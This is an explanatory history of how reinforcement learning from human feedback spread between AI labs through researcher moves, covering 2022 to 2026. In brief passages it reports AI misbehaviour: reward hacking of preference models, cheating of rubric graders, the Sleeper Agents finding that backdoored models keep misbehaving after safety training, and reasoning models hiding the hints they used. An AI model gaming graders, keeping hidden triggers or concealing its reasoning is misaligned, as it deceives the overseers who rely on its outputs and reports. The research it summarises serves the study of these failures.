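None of these algorithms requires human judgements. DPO needs preference pairs and GRPO needs scores, and either can come from people, another model or an automatic check. The spread of these algorithms therefore doesn't show that developers kept using human feedback, and few developers publish enough to calculate what share of their feedback comes from people.

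| Model | What the developer disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Kwai Keye-VL (2025) | 30,000 of about 580,000 preference samples had human annotations |
| Llama 3 (2024) | New human comparisons in all six rounds |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | About 150,000 pairs from automatic checks, with some human review |
| OffSeeker (2026) | About 21,000 pairs, all based on a model's scores |
| Mixtral (2024) | "Paired feedback", source not given |

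The clearest figure comes from the *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), in which Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, describes a model that answers questions about images and video. People annotated 30,000 of the samples used in this stage of its training, about 5% of the total. That share probably understates the human contribution, because 400,000 of the other samples came from public collections, some of which may contain human judgements. The company also credited the human annotations with improving this stage, so a sample from a person may contribute more than an average one.

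Meta reported that human annotations made up 2.4% of the examples it used to fine-tune Llama 3 in languages other than English. These were examples for the model to imitate, so the figure doesn't show how many comparisons came from people. For programming, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples and used automatic tests to catch many of the mistakes. It also relied mostly on synthetic data for long documents, because having people read and annotate them was impractical.

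Developers have reasons besides cost to use fewer human labellers. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, a model produced the best comparisons, although better instructions for the human labellers might have closed the gap. A person's opinion also adds little when an answer can be checked reliably.

Even with automatic checks, developers have a reason to collect preferences for open-ended tasks, from people or from models trained to imitate their judgements. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on tasks with verifiable answers did little for open-ended ones and sometimes made the model worse at them. Training only on open-ended tasks had the same effect on verifiable ones. Training on one kind and then the other gave much better results.

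## Researchers who changed labs after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

By April 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published long accounts of how they trained an assistant with RLHF, so a lab could learn the outline of the method without hiring anyone. But a new colleague could still bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings fail, how to manage labellers and what to try next. As late as November 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in the lecture slides *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the open literature on post-training still has "a lot of empty space" in ideas that will matter in five or more years.

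It is much harder to show that a particular hire supplied any of this. The move and the new employer's later papers are usually public, but there is rarely public evidence connecting them.

### Patents whose inventors changed firms

Economists have studied the same question using patents. Anyone can read a patent, so if a firm uses a patented idea more after hiring its inventor, the inventor probably contributed something beyond the text.

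In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) collected 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each with a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They matched each one with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor hadn't moved. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in its own patents over 12 years.

Comparing the two groups only after the move would exaggerate the effect, because the hiring firms had already cited their future recruits' patents more often than the matched ones. Firms tend to hire people whose work they find useful. Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the changes:

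effect = (recruit's patent after − before) − (matched patent after − before).

Suppose a firm's citations of the recruit's patent rise from 0.02 to 0.05 a year, while its citations of the matched patent rise from 0.01 to 0.02. The estimated effect is 0.02, which is the 0.03 gap after the move minus the 0.01 gap before it.

In the real data, the hiring firm's citations to each of the recruit's patents roughly tripled but remained rare, rising from 0.014 a year (about one every 71 years) to 0.040 (one every 25). Singh and Agrawal estimated the increase at 202% in their working paper and at 219% in the published version (2011).

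Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions. Inventors at the firm who were neither recruits nor their collaborators accounted for only a third. The researchers had expected the recruits' share to shrink as colleagues absorbed the new knowledge, but it stayed high for years. They quote the economist Herbert Simon's warning against treating an organisation as if it learned things, when "what has been learned is stored in individual heads".

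The method is limited because patent examiners add some of the citations, and a firm may hire an inventor because it already plans to enter that field, in which case it would have cited the patents more often anyway. The sample also leaves out recruits who stopped patenting after the move, for instance because they became managers. This matters for AI laboratories, where well-known recruits often lead teams.

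If RLHF spread in a similar way, a recruit's influence should be clearest in their own next papers and weaker in the work of everyone else at the lab. The moves after ChatGPT mostly appear to fit this pattern.

### From GopherCite and Sparrow to OpenAI

Several people who built DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow later moved to OpenAI. OpenAI listed Jacob Menick, the first-named author of the March 2022 GopherCite paper, as a contributor to ChatGPT that November. He had worked directly on reinforcement learning from human preferences, but so had many of his new colleagues, since OpenAI had worked on RLHF for language models since 2018. The first version of ChatGPT didn't search the web or quote sources, so it lacked GopherCite's most distinctive feature.

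Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, listed second and third on the Sparrow paper, were at OpenAI by June 2024. With Jan Leike and three others, they wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train a model to criticise code, so that labellers could find mistakes they would otherwise miss. On code containing errors a language model had made naturally, people preferred the critic model's comments to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

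This is the best candidate for an idea that came with the DeepMind recruits, but OpenAI probably already wanted to do the project. The Sparrow paper had argued that AI systems would need to help people judge difficult answers. In June 2022, before Sparrow was announced, OpenAI had published its own work on models that criticise summaries, and Leike had been arguing for assisted evaluation since 2018. McAleese and Trebacz probably brought skill and experience to the project.

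Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's first author, led the work on human data for the first Gemini models. By December 2024 Glaese was at OpenAI and was the last author of *Deliberative Alignment*. *Deliberative Alignment* describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety rules, then had another model judge their answers against those rules and used the judgements as a reward.

Sparrow had also checked answers against written rules. But OpenAI's judge, like Google's later critic, was closer to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which had been public for two years. The resemblance to Sparrow suggests that Glaese influenced OpenAI's judge, but doesn't prove it.

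### The 2020 summarisation team

The main contributors to OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper stayed together for a while. Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss were all listed as ChatGPT contributors. Jeff Wu, who had worked on human feedback since the 2019 paper, left OpenAI in 2024.

Daniel Ziegler, who had helped invent RLHF for language models, had left earlier. By 2022 he was at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and by January 2024 he was at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper Agents* reported that models trained to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger often kept doing so after safety training, including reinforcement learning.

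Lowe became interested in better ways to describe what people want. In a 2024 paper with members of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, he proposed asking people about the values behind their judgements instead of only asking which answer they prefer.

None of these moves brought RLHF to a lab that lacked it. Anthropic had used RLHF to train its own assistant well before Ziegler arrived, and the other new projects were research on the method's limits.

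### xAI starts with an Atari veteran

Elon Musk announced xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbots, in July 2023. Most of the eleven colleagues named in the announcement had worked at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft. One of them, Toby Pohlen, had worked directly on human feedback as a co-author (credited as Tobias Pohlen) of the 2018 Atari follow-up to the 2017 paper.

Four months later, xAI released Grok-1 and described it as fine-tuned with extensive feedback from people and from an earlier model, Grok-0. The description is too short to show whether xAI trained a reward model. With Pohlen, xAI had someone who understood the method from early on, but by late 2023 it could also have followed Meta's detailed account of Llama 2 or used public code.

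xAI's later disclosures are brief, but its 2025 model card for Grok 4 listed human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by models among its reinforcement learning techniques. For Grok 4.1, released that November, the company used its own reasoning models as reward models for qualities that can't be verified automatically, such as style and personality. It also employed a large staff of "AI tutors" to label and write data. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 generalist tutors and planned to hire many more specialists.

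These disclosures suggest that xAI shifted from seeking general labellers towards seeking experts in particular subjects, but they don't give the share of feedback that came from people.

### Jan Leike joins Anthropic

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety at OpenAI "has taken a backseat to shiny products". He had worked on human feedback at two laboratories, but his move did not introduce RLHF to Anthropic, which had already been using it for more than two years.

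His new team worked on scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. It also worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor to see whether it can do better than the labels, and on using AI systems to do alignment research, known as automated alignment research. RLHF depends on judges who can tell which answer is better, and all three subjects deal with that weakness.

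According to Data Phoenix, Leike was to report to Jared Kaplan, and Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would report to Leike as the team took shape.

The closest thing to a change in published methods came about a year later, in June 2025, with *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Leike was its last-named author. The method searches for a consistent set of labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels, without any supplied by people.

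The researchers used such labels to train a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model and the assistant both did better than versions trained with human labels, which directly challenges the usual way of training a reward model. But this was an experiment, and it doesn't show that Anthropic trains its products this way.

It also isn't clear how much of the idea was Leike's. The paper fits both Anthropic's work on replacing human labels, which dated back to Constitutional AI in 2022, and the work on weak-to-strong generalisation that Leike's team at OpenAI had published in December 2023. Leike did, however, continue his own line of research at a new employer, much as the inventors in the patent study did.

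### John Schulman's six months at Anthropic

John Schulman led the work on PPO and the team that built ChatGPT, so probably few people knew more about making RLHF work in a product. In August 2024 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In February 2025 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic.

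Schulman had only six months at Anthropic in which to change how the company trained its models, and the public evidence of his work there concerns a different subject. He co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which found that when models used hints slipped into multiple-choice questions, their written reasoning often didn't mention them. Leike also co-wrote the paper, as did Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on Sparrow, and Vladimir Mikulik, who had worked on GopherCite, so Anthropic had also hired from DeepMind's early RLHF teams.

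Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few weeks after Schulman announced his departure. The timing doesn't show that the two were connected, since OpenAI had released a reasoning model the previous September and every large developer was working on one. No change in how Anthropic uses human feedback can be traced to him.

### RLHF as a 90-minute tutorial

Schulman became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Its Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models without running the hardware themselves. Tinker's documentation includes lessons on RLHF that show how a company led by some of ChatGPT's builders teaches the method.

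Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning from Preferences* teaches the published version of RLHF. It takes what it calls the standard pipeline from the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's 2022 paper, of which Schulman co-wrote only the first. It takes DPO from the Stanford paper.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Full RLHF Pipeline*, a customer starts with a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, trains it to imitate answers written by people, and then trains a preference model on comparisons that Anthropic released. The preference model reads two answers together and picks one, while OpenAI's reward models score each answer separately.

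During reinforcement learning, the policy generates four answers to each prompt. The preference model compares every pair twice, once in each order, to counter any bias toward the first answer. Each answer is therefore in six comparisons, and its reward depends on the share it wins, which is 0.83 for an answer that wins five.

The tutorial takes about an hour and a half. In 2020 OpenAI needed about 320 GPU-days to run reinforcement learning on a slightly smaller model. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tutorial stops after 40 training steps and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. But a customer with no experience of RLHF can now complete all three stages in an afternoon.

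The policy's win rate is supposed to rise from about 45% to 70% in those 40 steps, and to about 98% after 200. The 98% figure may overstate the improvement because the same preference model supplies the reward and determines the win rate. A policy that exploits that model's errors would also score well, as OpenAI's over-trained summariser did.

### Inkling and its automated graders

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a 975-billion-parameter model intended mainly as a starting point for customers to adapt, rather than as the strongest model available.

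In the first stage of Inkling's post-training, Thinking Machines trained it to imitate synthetic data from several open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This stage used only a small part of the computing. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, which involved more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to Raschka's independent summary.

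The rewards are quite different from InstructGPT's. TraeAI's *Inkling*, a repost of the company's announcement, includes a description of two automated graders for questions whose answers are hard to check:

- The rubric grader compares an answer with a checklist of what a good one should contain. A model can cheat it by listing many plausible facts in the hope that some are on the checklist.
- The claims grader searches the web to verify each factual claim and penalises those that don't hold up, which makes this kind of cheating costly.

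Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to express the right amount of confidence. For forecasts it used proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting an honest probability. The Brier score is a common example. It penalises a forecast p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

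which is smallest when p = q. The company ran this training on real questions whose outcomes were already known.

For short factual questions, the reward favored answering only when the model was likely to be right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is greater than 0 only when p is above 75%.

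OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because labellers had been asked to reward humility. A labeller can reward a cautious tone without knowing whether the caution is justified. Checking answers against known outcomes makes that mistake less likely, but it works only for questions that have them.

None of the rewards in this description comes from people comparing answers. The company created some of its training tasks by hand, and people compared Inkling's web pages with other models' in an outside test of the finished model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and its *Training Data Documentation* describe data sources in general terms and don't mention labellers or preference data. NVIDIA's developer page, *Inkling*, lists the labelling method as undisclosed.

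The company does have a use for human preferences. In a job advert on Jobverse, it sought a researcher to combine "human feedback, preference data, and synthetic examples" and to build systems for high-quality human labelling. The advert is evidence of what the company wanted to do, but it doesn't establish what went into Inkling.

Thinking Machines Lab continued the move towards automated judgement with its next model, Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November 2026. It trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. In many of them, an AI agent graded how the model had approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

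Some of the people who had made RLHF famous built a new training system whose published rewards are mostly automatic. They had a lot of experience with human feedback, but other rewards had become available by 2026, and a recruit's past work is a poor guide to which rewards a new employer will use.

### Meta buys experience with reasoning models

Thinking Machines soon lost some of its founders. Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). In August, Meta hired Luke Metz, another co-founder and a contributor to the original ChatGPT, for its work on "superintelligence", according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

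Metz followed a much larger group that Meta had recruited in the summer of 2025. The best-known was Shengjia Zhao, who had also worked on ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group also included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Others came from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several had worked on post-training.

When Meta introduced these recruits, it mainly cited their work on reasoning models, image generation and voice. The company had trained Llama 2 with RLHF two years earlier, so it had little need to hire them for the basic method. The recruits must have played a large part in rebuilding Meta's training system for Muse Spark, which came out within a year. But Meta has published too little about that training for anyone to link a particular recruit to any use of human feedback.

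### Where the 2017 authors work now

At least three of the 2017 paper's six authors have since worked at Anthropic, which didn't exist at the time. The table gives the latest year in which each person is known to have held the listed post.

| Author | Post | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center and member of OpenAI's nonprofit board | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 2026 |
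| Jan Leike | Leader of an alignment team at Anthropic | 2025 |
| Tom Brown | Co-founder of Anthropic, working there | 2025 |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind | 2025 |
| Miljan Martic | Researcher at DeepMind | 2018 |

Martic's entry comes from the reward modelling paper he wrote with Leike and Legg, so it is too old to show where he works now.

Christiano most recently returned to OpenAI, where he had started this work, after serving as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, dated 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the company's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. The role is supervisory, so it gives no reason to expect a change in how the company trains its models.

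Christiano joined because he thought there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI systems very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In November, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view of current training methods in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
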